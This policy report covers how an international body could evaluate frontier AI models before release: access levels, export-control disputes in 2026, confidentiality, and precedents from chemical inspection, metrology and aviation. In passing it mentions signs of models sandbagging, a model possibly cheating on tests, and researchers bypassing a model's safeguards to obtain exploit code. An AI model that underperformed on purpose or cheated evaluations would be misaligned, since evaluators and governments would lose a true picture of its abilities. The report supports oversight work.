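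With fine-tuning access, the evaluator can train the model further on its own data. This can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed, so the evaluator can better estimate the most that a determined attacker could get from the model.

With a developer's internal records, an evaluator can check the company's claims and look for gaps in its tests. These records include details of the training data, the developer's own test results and descriptions of its safeguards. The least a developer can give is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full test transcripts would be much more useful, since the evaluator could see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

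The deepest level is access to the model weights, the parameters that make up the model, and to its internal signals as it runs. Researchers have used such access on open models to find harmful behaviour that never appeared in ordinary answers, including signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has tried it on a closed model, so its value there is still inferred. This level also poses the greatest risk to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. However, the evaluator can run many of these tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

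The length of access matters as much as its depth. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones based on the first results. During longer testing, however, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version that nobody outside has tested.

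Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer fine-tuning and log-probabilities without serious security risks. An international body could sensibly request these first, because they would let it assess how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, which is what governments most need to know. The case for deeper access is strongest when a decision to release the model depends on the evaluation's result.

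### How Britain lost and regained access in 2026

The British institute has always relied on developers' consent to test their models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, in what the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called voluntary collaboration. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when the government was asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, it replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

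In early June 2026, the institute was still getting access by developers' consent. A minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June, Fable with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyber defence.

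Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Britain asked for an exemption and was refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

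The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

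The order rested on a disputed reading of export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and a bill before Congress would give it the power the order seems to assume it already has. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the rules suit the transfer of a file better than a service that answers requests continuously. An international body would be unwise to rely on these objections, since even a successful lawsuit might be decided too late for a test lasting 20 days.

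The US government also used requests, which need no legal basis. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August it decided to show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that this left allies unsure how the framework would work.

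Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost access altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the United States would review frontier models in future.

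Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects the report with the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 under the same policy, but it gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

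The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit reports that he had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. According to The Indian Express, when asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

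Unlike Britain, a new international body would have no king and no long alliance with Washington, and it might include member states that American officials trust much less. The June order would have hurt such a body even more than the September request. The order was based on nationality, so a multinational team could not have avoided it by moving to the United States or working in Anthropic's offices.

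For each model, such a body would therefore need a contract with the developer and standing permission from the developer's home government. The letter of 26 June offers a precedent, since it exempted both the trusted partners and their foreign employees. An evaluator could ask for the same exemption before it begins work. No American government is likely to give up its power to suspend access in an emergency, but it might accept a time limit and a duty to give reasons. The body should also test models from several countries, so that one government can't stop all of the body's work at once.

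### Stronger grounds than consent

The American government also relies on consent, at least formally. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic let it test models before release under arrangements with no statutory basis, according to The Next Web. Unlike an international evaluator, it can put pressure on a company that refuses. An executive order of 2 June asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before they release them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for these models and decides which ones meet it. An international evaluator would not know which models were subject to this review. If it started its own review after the American one, such as the voluntary 30-day review proposed by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the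 two reviews could delay a release by two months. Testing at the same time as the Americans would avoid the added delay, if they agreed.

Governments can also make evaluation a condition of market entry, as they do with testing for medicines. If several large markets accepted the same evaluator's report, a developer would have a commercial reason to cooperate. This works only while the developer wants those customers. A condition of sale would not stop it from launching elsewhere first, or from using a powerful model internally without ever selling it.

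Domestic law can go further by giving a regulator the right to demand access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies, or when the Commission needs to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

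The Commission could use its power to appoint experts to bring in staff from an international body. However, the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they are a poor basis for testing a model months before its launch. The Act also can't override an American export order. A company that couldn't comply with both could take its model off the European market, and in June Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours.

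A treaty could bind the government that issues export orders. Under the law of treaties, a state may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so an export order that kept out the treaty's inspectors would normally be a breach. The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security. The treaty's strength would then depend on how narrow that exception was, for example whether it expired after a set number of days. A treaty also gives other states few ways to make a powerful country comply.

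### Working inside a developer's security rules

Once the evaluator has permission, someone still has to decide where to run the tests. The weights are safest on the developer's premises or servers, but there the developer might see the evaluator's private tests and train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly.

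One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, an international body could run its secret tests remotely from its own secure rooms, under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping or studying the questions. It could send staff to the developer's site for work that needs the weights or internal records.

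Brundage and colleagues also recommend methods from company mergers. Buyers often study confidential documents in a "clean room", a physically or digitally isolated space, and use a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. For an AI evaluator, this could mean that staff who learn how one company builds its models do not later assess its rivals. Each person would see only what their task required, on monitored devices whose access expired automatically.

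Security clearances are harder to arrange for a multinational team. National governments issue them and honour each other's only by agreement, so the body could not issue clearances that every member had to accept. Export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some of a developer's information. Brundage and colleagues think that the most demanding audits, such as checks on an agreement between the United States and China, may need both clearances and auditors from several jurisdictions. They consider such audits infeasible today. In practice, some of the team would have to trust colleagues from other countries about evidence they could not see themselves. This would be easier to accept if every group with restricted access included people of at least two nationalities.

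The body must also be accountable for leaks. Confidentiality agreements can make individuals liable, and professional sanctions can end an auditor's career. But treaty organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a developer might have nobody to sue. A private association could be sued, but it might not be able to afford compensation for a stolen model. Developers would reasonably ask for insurance, binding arbitration and a promise to waive immunity for staff who leak on purpose.

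Companies will also want to read reports before publication. A company should have a fixed period to correct factual errors and request the removal of trade secrets, but no say over the conclusions. An independent mediator should settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, a company could get a more favorable report by withholding more information.

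Some results are too dangerous to publish even if the developer has no objection. The Canadian institute's paper on selective disclosure proposes withholding hazardous test data and publishing as much of the rest as possible. That is a reasonable rule for publication, but an international body would also have to decide which of its members may see the withheld data.

Suppose a model finds a way to break into widely used software. The public could learn the model's overall score and how the evaluators tested it. Member governments could learn that it can attack this kind of system, and roughly how soon open-weight models might be able to do the same. The working attack should go to the model's developer, to the software's maker, who can fix the flaw, and to as few others as possible. States would have to accept in advance that membership does not entitle them to everything the evaluators find,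 or they would fight over who gets to see the first serious finding.

### What chemical weapons inspectors do differently

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the obvious precedent because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter private factories that hold trade secrets. The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, in which a member state that suspects another of a violation asks the OPCW to inspect a site there. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can use "managed access" to limit what inspectors see and protect sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons.

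The convention lets the state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn the rest of a company's recipe. It may also have inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it may let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part does not violate the convention.

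OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The inspected state sees the inspectors' final report and can attach comments, but it can't change the findings. If a staff member leaks confidential information, the Director-General can discipline them and waive their immunity, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the OPCW itself is not liable for the breach.

An AI evaluator could copy much of this. The duty to offer other evidence would be especially useful, because a developer that refused to allow fine-tuning, for example, would have to show in another way that its safeguards could survive it. The written right to comment would also be better than private negotiations over a draft.

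The comparison with chemical inspection fails because the tests differ. A chemical inspector can look for a listed substance without learning how the factory makes anything else, and covering a machine may not affect the key measurement. No comparable list exists for models, and hiding a model's internal workings can hide the evidence, so an evaluator who is denied deeper access gets a less reliable answer about what the model can do. Models also change faster than factories, so a finding may soon describe a version that nobody uses.

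The results also carry different risks. A transcript of a successful cyber attack may show readers how to repeat it, whereas a report that inspectors found sarin does not teach anyone to make it. The chemical precedent is also only partly tested. The OPCW has inspected thousands of sites under its routine procedures, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The most demanding form of managed access has therefore been tried only in exercises, in which no one had a real weapon to hide.

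## Making test results comparable and accepted across borders

Most governments are unlikely to get early access to a frontier model, so they will have to rely on results from an institute in another country. Governments already rely on one another's measurements of weights, chemicals and aircraft. The systems that allow this each took decades to build, and they differ in how much a country must accept from the others.

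### How measurement institutes came to trust one another

In 1875, seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris. It created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a laboratory that kept a metal metre bar and a metal kilogram and compared national copies with them. Over about a century, the metal kilogram and its copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which of them had changed. Since 2019, a constant of nature has defined the kilogram instead.

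Countries that shared a standard kilogram were not obliged to accept each other's calibration certificates. The CIPM, the committee that supervises the BIPM, addressed this in its *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another. National measurement institutes from 38 states signed the arrangement that year, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement* by AIST, Japan's national measurement institute.

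The system is based on "key comparisons", which test the main techniques in a field. The most experienced laboratories measure the same thing, and a committee of specialists works out a reference value from their results. Regional groups then repeat the comparison with more laboratories. A few laboratories take part in both rounds, which links the two sets of results.

An institute that wants others to recognise its certificates also needs a quality assurance system. It declares what it can measure and how precisely, its regional group reviews the claim, and experts from other institutes may visit. A joint committee of the regional groups then analyses the claim, and the BIPM publishes approved claims in a public database, along with the comparisons that support them.

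The penalties are mild. If an institute's results keep deviating significantly from the reference value, the database records the problem, and the institute must either withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty for it. The arrangement is not binding under national or international law. It covers only the institutes themselves, and any of them can leave with six months' notice.

A network of AI institutes could sign a similar arrangement without a treaty. But the measurement institutes were backed by a 124-year-old treaty organisation, and their first provisional entries drew on comparisons made since about 1988. The CIPM described its aim as extending confidence that already existed. The AI institutes have published only three joint exercises, so they would be trying to create that confidence while formalising it.

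The system also takes a lot of resources to run. In *The CIPM MRA*, Henson (2015) counted 98 signatory institutes and another 152 that they had designated. A year later the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries on what institutes could measure. *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, 2016) called the arrangement a great success but noted how many resources it consumed. Carrying out the reforms took until October 2019, when the BIPM finished renewing the database (BIPM, *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*).

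### A score for agreement between laboratories

Laboratories often use this score to check whether a result agrees with a reference:

E = (x − r) / √(U² + V²)

Here x is the laboratory's result and r is the reference value. U and V are their expanded uncertainties, the margins around each value that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A magnitude above 1 means the two values differ by more than their uncertainties account for.

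Suppose an institute reports that a model solves 62% of a set of tasks, plus or minus 6 points, and the reference value is 70%, plus or minus 4. The difference is −8 points. The combined margin is √(36 + 16), or about 7.2, so E ≈ −1.11 and the institute's result disagrees with the reference. The formula squares the margins before adding them because independent errors partly cancel out. If the reference value were an average that included the institute's own result, the errors would not be independent and the formula would need adjusting.

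An institute can pass by claiming less precision. With a margin of 7 points instead of 6, E would be −0.99 and the results would count as consistent. The measurement institutes allow this, but they publish the larger margin so that customers who need more precision can go elsewhere. A government deciding whose AI tests to rely on would also need to know the margins.

For AI, evaluators also have to decide what the margin covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A score of 62% on 250 questions has a margin of about 6 points if those questions are treated as a sample from a larger set. But if two institutes ask the same 250 questions, any difference in their scores must come from how they ran the test, not from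 the choice of questions. If repeat runs varied by 2 points at each institute, E in the example would be about −2.8, a much clearer disagreement.

NIST found that a common way of calculating the margin of error makes it too wide for a fixed set of questions, which would hide real disagreements between institutes. NIST also found that some tasks need more repeat runs than others. Models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic puzzles, but they answered each table question more consistently. An institute that ran each logic puzzle only once would learn less about the model than the average score suggests.

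### Why AI results are harder to compare

Two institutes testing a hosted model may not test the same version, because the developer can change it between their tests, sometimes without telling them. Laboratories comparing measurements of mass avoid this problem by passing the same object around. Institutes can do the equivalent by all testing the same downloaded model, as the Network has done, but success with a downloaded model does not prove that they could test a closed model equally well.

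Prompts, tools and effort also affect the result, as the Network's pilot showed when three institutes got different scores from the same model. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) calls for evaluations to be reproducible, so that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and portable, so that another institution can run them on its own computers without rebuilding them. It cites an experiment in which results on one science test varied noticeably over ten runs, even with the same wording and structure.

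Sharing all the code would remove many differences between institutes' results, but an institute that runs someone else's code copies its mistakes. A comparison would be more informative with two rounds. In one, every institute would run the same code, to check their computers and settings. In the other, each institute would build its own test from a written description, to check whether the description is good enough.

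A deeper problem is that there is no true value to compare results with. Suppose four institutes report that a model solves 60% of some cyber tasks and a fifth, with better prompts and tools, gets 75%. If the reference is 60% and every margin is 4 points, the fifth institute's E is about 2.7. In a comparison of weights, that would suggest the laboratory had made an error. But the fifth institute may have done the best work, by finding abilities that the others missed and an attacker could use. Or it may have tuned its prompts to those particular questions, or failed to notice that the model was cheating.

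One solution is to let the test method define the quantity being measured. A fuel's octane number is the result it gives in a standard test engine run in a prescribed way, so laboratories can compare results without needing a true value that exists apart from the test. AI institutes could likewise fix the model, prompts, tools and token limit, and compare the resulting scores using E. Each institute would report a best-effort score separately, and the others would try to reproduce the highest one, because averaging these scores would reward institutes for trying less hard.

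When a reference value is unsuitable, the measurement institutes instead publish the difference between each pair of laboratories' results, along with its uncertainty. AI institutes could start this way, since nobody would have to decide whose score is correct.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* supports part of this approach. It advises evaluators to record every change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A second institute can use this log to see whether a high score came from a better technique or from fitting the test questions. The guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. This could hinder mutual recognition, because a country that can afford only the cheaper version might find that others reject its results.

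Results from secret tests are the hardest for another laboratory to reproduce. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that scores models on hidden data using common metrics, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme began with models that handle images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Using a single operator avoids differences between laboratories, but makes everyone depend on that operator's judgement. An international body could hold several hidden test sets, lend one to each national institute under seal, and check whether the institutes rank the same models similarly.

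### How countries accept one another's chemical safety data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a system that goes further than the measurement institutes' arrangement. A 1981 decision by its council requires members to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the tests followed OECD guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. The OECD's founding convention makes such decisions binding on members, so governments did not need a new treaty. Non-member countries have been able to join the system since 1997, and India, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa are among those that have.

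The test guidelines are detailed. Guideline 471, for example, describes how to test whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria, including which strains and controls to use. A company that follows it in one country does not have to repeat the test for regulators in another. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

The laboratory rules grew partly out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American regulators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large commercial laboratory, had fabricated safety data. Good laboratory practice now requires a named study director, a quality assurance team that is independent of the study, and an archive of the raw data. Government inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies. Inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate each national inspection programme.

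The obligation covers only data. Two governments can accept the same study and still disagree about whether to allow the chemical, because they weigh its risks and benefits differently. This limit probably made the system easier to join, since governments kept the final decision.

An AI version could work much the same way. Evaluators would archive every transcript, prompt and grading decision, and an inspector would pick a finished study and try to reconstruct its score from the records. Developers could also run some tests themselves under inspection, as chemical companies do, which would help with the shortage of government testers. Inspection would then be much more important, because a developer has a reason to underreport dangerous abilities.

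The main obstacle is how quickly AI models improve. Chemical guidelines can take years to write and validate, and an AI guideline that took as long and named specific tasks might be useless by the time governments adopted it. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could be harmful, and propose that a standing group of independent researchers in the EU keep them up to date. A workable guideline could set the slow-changing rules, on records, unseen questions and checks on graders, and let a technical committee replace the tasks.

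### Standards and accreditation for AI testers

Laboratories in most fields work to standards from two private international organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, such as competent staff, validated methods and impartiality. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory meets these requirements for particular kinds of test, so accreditation for testing toys does not cover testing medicines.

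Another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, covers the accreditation bodies. These bodies also evaluate each other, and since 2001 many have recognised each other's accreditations under an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. A buyer in one country can then trust a report from a laboratory in another without knowing the laboratory or its accreditor.

AI evaluation has few of the detailed, validated methods that such a system needs. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against. Certification is evidence that a company has suitable procedures, but it does not show whether the company's model can break into a network.

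NIST has published several documents that might eventually fill the gap. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. The Network's guide still cited the draft in July.

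A second draft, NIST AI 200-2, was open for comments from 7 August to 6 October, according to NIST. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That would help a hospital choosing software, but the more an organisation tailors a test to its own needs, the less useful the result is to anyone else.

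In November NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about human uplift. "SI" stands for superintelligence, which is also in CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Network's guide left out uplift, so the members could take it up after they have dealt with agents.

Publishing guidance is much easier than using it to accredit a laboratory. An accreditor needs requirements that a laboratory can clearly fail, and advice that depends on the evaluator's goals is hard to turn into such requirements. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further by requiring a developer's model evaluations to be reproducible and valid both under test conditions and beyond them. Accreditors would still need to agree on what evidence is enough, such as how many times a laboratory must repeat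 a test.

Accreditation may also have to cover the organisations that write the tests. Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 models and keeps the questions hidden from developers. A foreign institute asked to accept a DualChem score would need to know that someone independent had checked both the questions and the testing laboratory.

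Publication is another weak point. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally, and NIST has since published more guidance on methods. But the metrology system depends on a database that anyone can read. If a government can stop its institute from publishing results, other countries may share the institute's methods without seeing its results.

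### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes certifying countries. The plan relies on a ban on imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. Member states could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs, and the certifying organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

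The incentive to join is strong in principle, because a country outside the system would lose customers. But the import ban would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and a user can reach an online service without anything passing through customs. Member states would have to rely on declarations from companies or limit the ban to AI products themselves.

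Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests barring countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced AI chips. Chips are easier to control than the controlled nuclear goods he considers, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers learned to train frontier models across scattered computers.

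Withholding chips puts pressure on countries that buy them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of withholding market access. A country with a large market and its own leading developers can stay outside without losing much, and its participation matters most.

Civil aviation is the closest working precedent. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must recognise another state's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards. Since 1999 it has also run mandatory audits of states, examining areas such as their aviation laws, inspector training and airline licensing. ICAO publishes how fully each state has put these elements into practice.

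ICAO's audits are effective when the countries that airlines want to fly to act on the findings, as they did with Thailand. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and the US aviation regulator lowered its rating of Thailand later that year. Thai officials then recertified their airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. Other countries remained free to reach their own conclusions, and the United States kept its lower rating until 2025.

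An audit of a state can still miss a dangerous product. The US aviation regulator was one of the most respected in the world when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Other countries largely relied on that certification. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and the EU grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the United States did. Certifying countries for AI would carry the same risk, and a harmful model could spread much faster than an aircraft. The certifier should therefore retest a few models from each country as well as examine the regulator's paperwork.

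Aviation auditors could also work from decades of agreed technical standards. An AI certifier starting now would have to judge regulators before anyone had settled what a good evaluation looks like. Jurisdictional certification is therefore a poor first step, though it could later build on a system for comparing laboratories.

### Choosing what to recognise and who can lose recognition

Recognition could cover methods, results or release decisions. Recognising a method means agreeing that it is a sound way to test, which the Network's members are already close to doing. Each country would still have to run the test itself. Recognising results means that one government uses another institute's score as if its own institute had produced it. This would be especially useful when only one country has early access to a model.

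Recognising release decisions would mean that if one government allowed a model, the others would have to as well. Developers would welcome a single approval, but governments disagree about how much risk to accept, and one regulator's mistake can spread to others, as happened with the 737 MAX. For now, it is better to copy the OECD's limit. Members would accept each other's test data but decide for themselves how to act on it, and they would have the right to ask for the transcripts or repeat a test when they had specific doubts.

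The shortage of experts complicates the choice of accreditor. ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from offering the testing services they accredit, to prevent conflicts of interest. If an international evaluator tested frontier models and also accredited national institutes, it would be judging organisations that do the same work. Existing accreditation bodies are independent but know little about frontier AI. They could check records, staff and impartiality, while experts lent by several institutes judged the technical work. Those experts would not review their own country's institute.

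Checking every result would take too long. The measurement institutes check a few demanding measurements and use them to support a much longer list of services. AI institutes could do the same by testing a set of frozen models on hidden tasks, perhaps twice a year. An institute that passed could list a service such as "automated cyber tests, up to four hours, within 5 points", and the listing would stay valid for new models until the next check. It would not cover biology or much longer tasks.

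Founders also have to decide whether a laboratory, a developer or a whole country can be suspended. Suspending a country puts pressure on its government but punishes laboratories that did nothing wrong. Suspending the United States would also be hard, because the other members need information about American models. Suspending one institute's recognition for one kind of test is more realistic. The measurement institutes' joint committee works by consensus, and a similar AI committee might never agree to suspend a powerful member, so the rules should make this kind of suspension automatic when an institute's results repeatedly differ from the others' and it can't explain why. Before any suspension, the other institutes should try to reproduce the unusual result, in case the institute has found an ability they missed.

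## Founding a body without a new treaty

An international evaluator needs staff to run comparisons, keep tests secret and sign contracts with developers, but it can employ them without a new treaty. Its founders can set up an association or company under one country's private law, as AI companies are trying to do, or persuade an existing international organisation to start a programme. Governments have done this at the United Nations, though so far only to assess research.

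### A consortium of developers and evaluators

A company that wants an outside evaluation of its model can usually choose the evaluator. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that this could start a race to the bottom. There were also few evaluators to choose from, with only six organisations on their September 2023 list. Of these, only the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had a publicly known partnership with an AI company.

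Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and evaluators. It would link its members with governments, set standards quickly and advise regulators, including on which evaluators to trust. The researchers left the consortium's legal form open and considered an intergovernmental organisation as one possibility. But they leaned towards a body that no single government controlled, which could be a private association.

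A developer would apply to the consortium before training a new model. The consortium would classify the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by how much computing power its training would use. Both classes would face equally rigorous tests, but evaluators of a frontier model would also keep searching for dangerous abilities that nobody had anticipated. If they found one, they would quickly tell other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers share new software flaws. Developers might then pause work on similar models, and the consortium would write a new standard test. When a more capable generation arrived, models the size of the previous generation would move into the fringe class.

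The consortium could also assign evaluators to each frontier model. It would certify a limited number of evaluators for each type of risk and fix the price of their work. Each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered hiding the evaluators' identities from developers, but doubted that this was realistic in such a small field. They noted that fixed prices might need an exemption from American antitrust law.

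Assigning evaluators is the most useful part of the plan, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. A new body could adopt this part without the fixed prices, for example by paying evaluators from a common fund.

The plan for founding the consortium has six steps:

1. Collect feedback from AI researchers, think tanks and potential members.
2. Study similar organisations.
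3. Hold a workshop on how to structure the consortium.
4. Assemble a new team to write a detailed plan.
5. Raise money for that plan.
6. Choose an advisory board, a board of directors and executives, then admit evaluators and begin work.

Most of the hard decisions fall in the fourth step. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle who should pay, or whether developers should have the same rights as other members. They suggested starting with a pilot involving a few willing evaluators and at least one developer if support was weak. The pilot seems a better first step than the workshop because it would show whether a developer would accept an evaluator it had not chosen.

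One of their precedents, the Geosynthetic Institute, shows that such a mixed membership can work. Its members include manufacturers, testing laboratories, universities and US government agencies. It accredits laboratories, certifies products and writes specifications for the industrial fabrics that engineers use to drain and stabilise soil. But a dangerous AI model from a country outside the consortium could still harm the members, whereas a bad fabric mostly harms the people near it, and a country can refuse to import it.

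### Hassabis's plan for an American standards body

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that a consortium built even partly around one nation's priorities would struggle to get researchers elsewhere to cooperate. The plan that gained the industry's support in 2026 nonetheless starts with the United States. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published in July, called on the country to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

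FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it. The law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA can fine or expel its members, so it has much more power than an ordinary trade association.

The new body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis would apply the rules to open and closed models from any country, and exempt models below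 the frontier. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Defining the frontier by benchmarks instead of computing power can catch a model that became very capable with little training. But nobody can run the benchmarks until the model exists, whereas the 2023 consortium would have been involved before training began.

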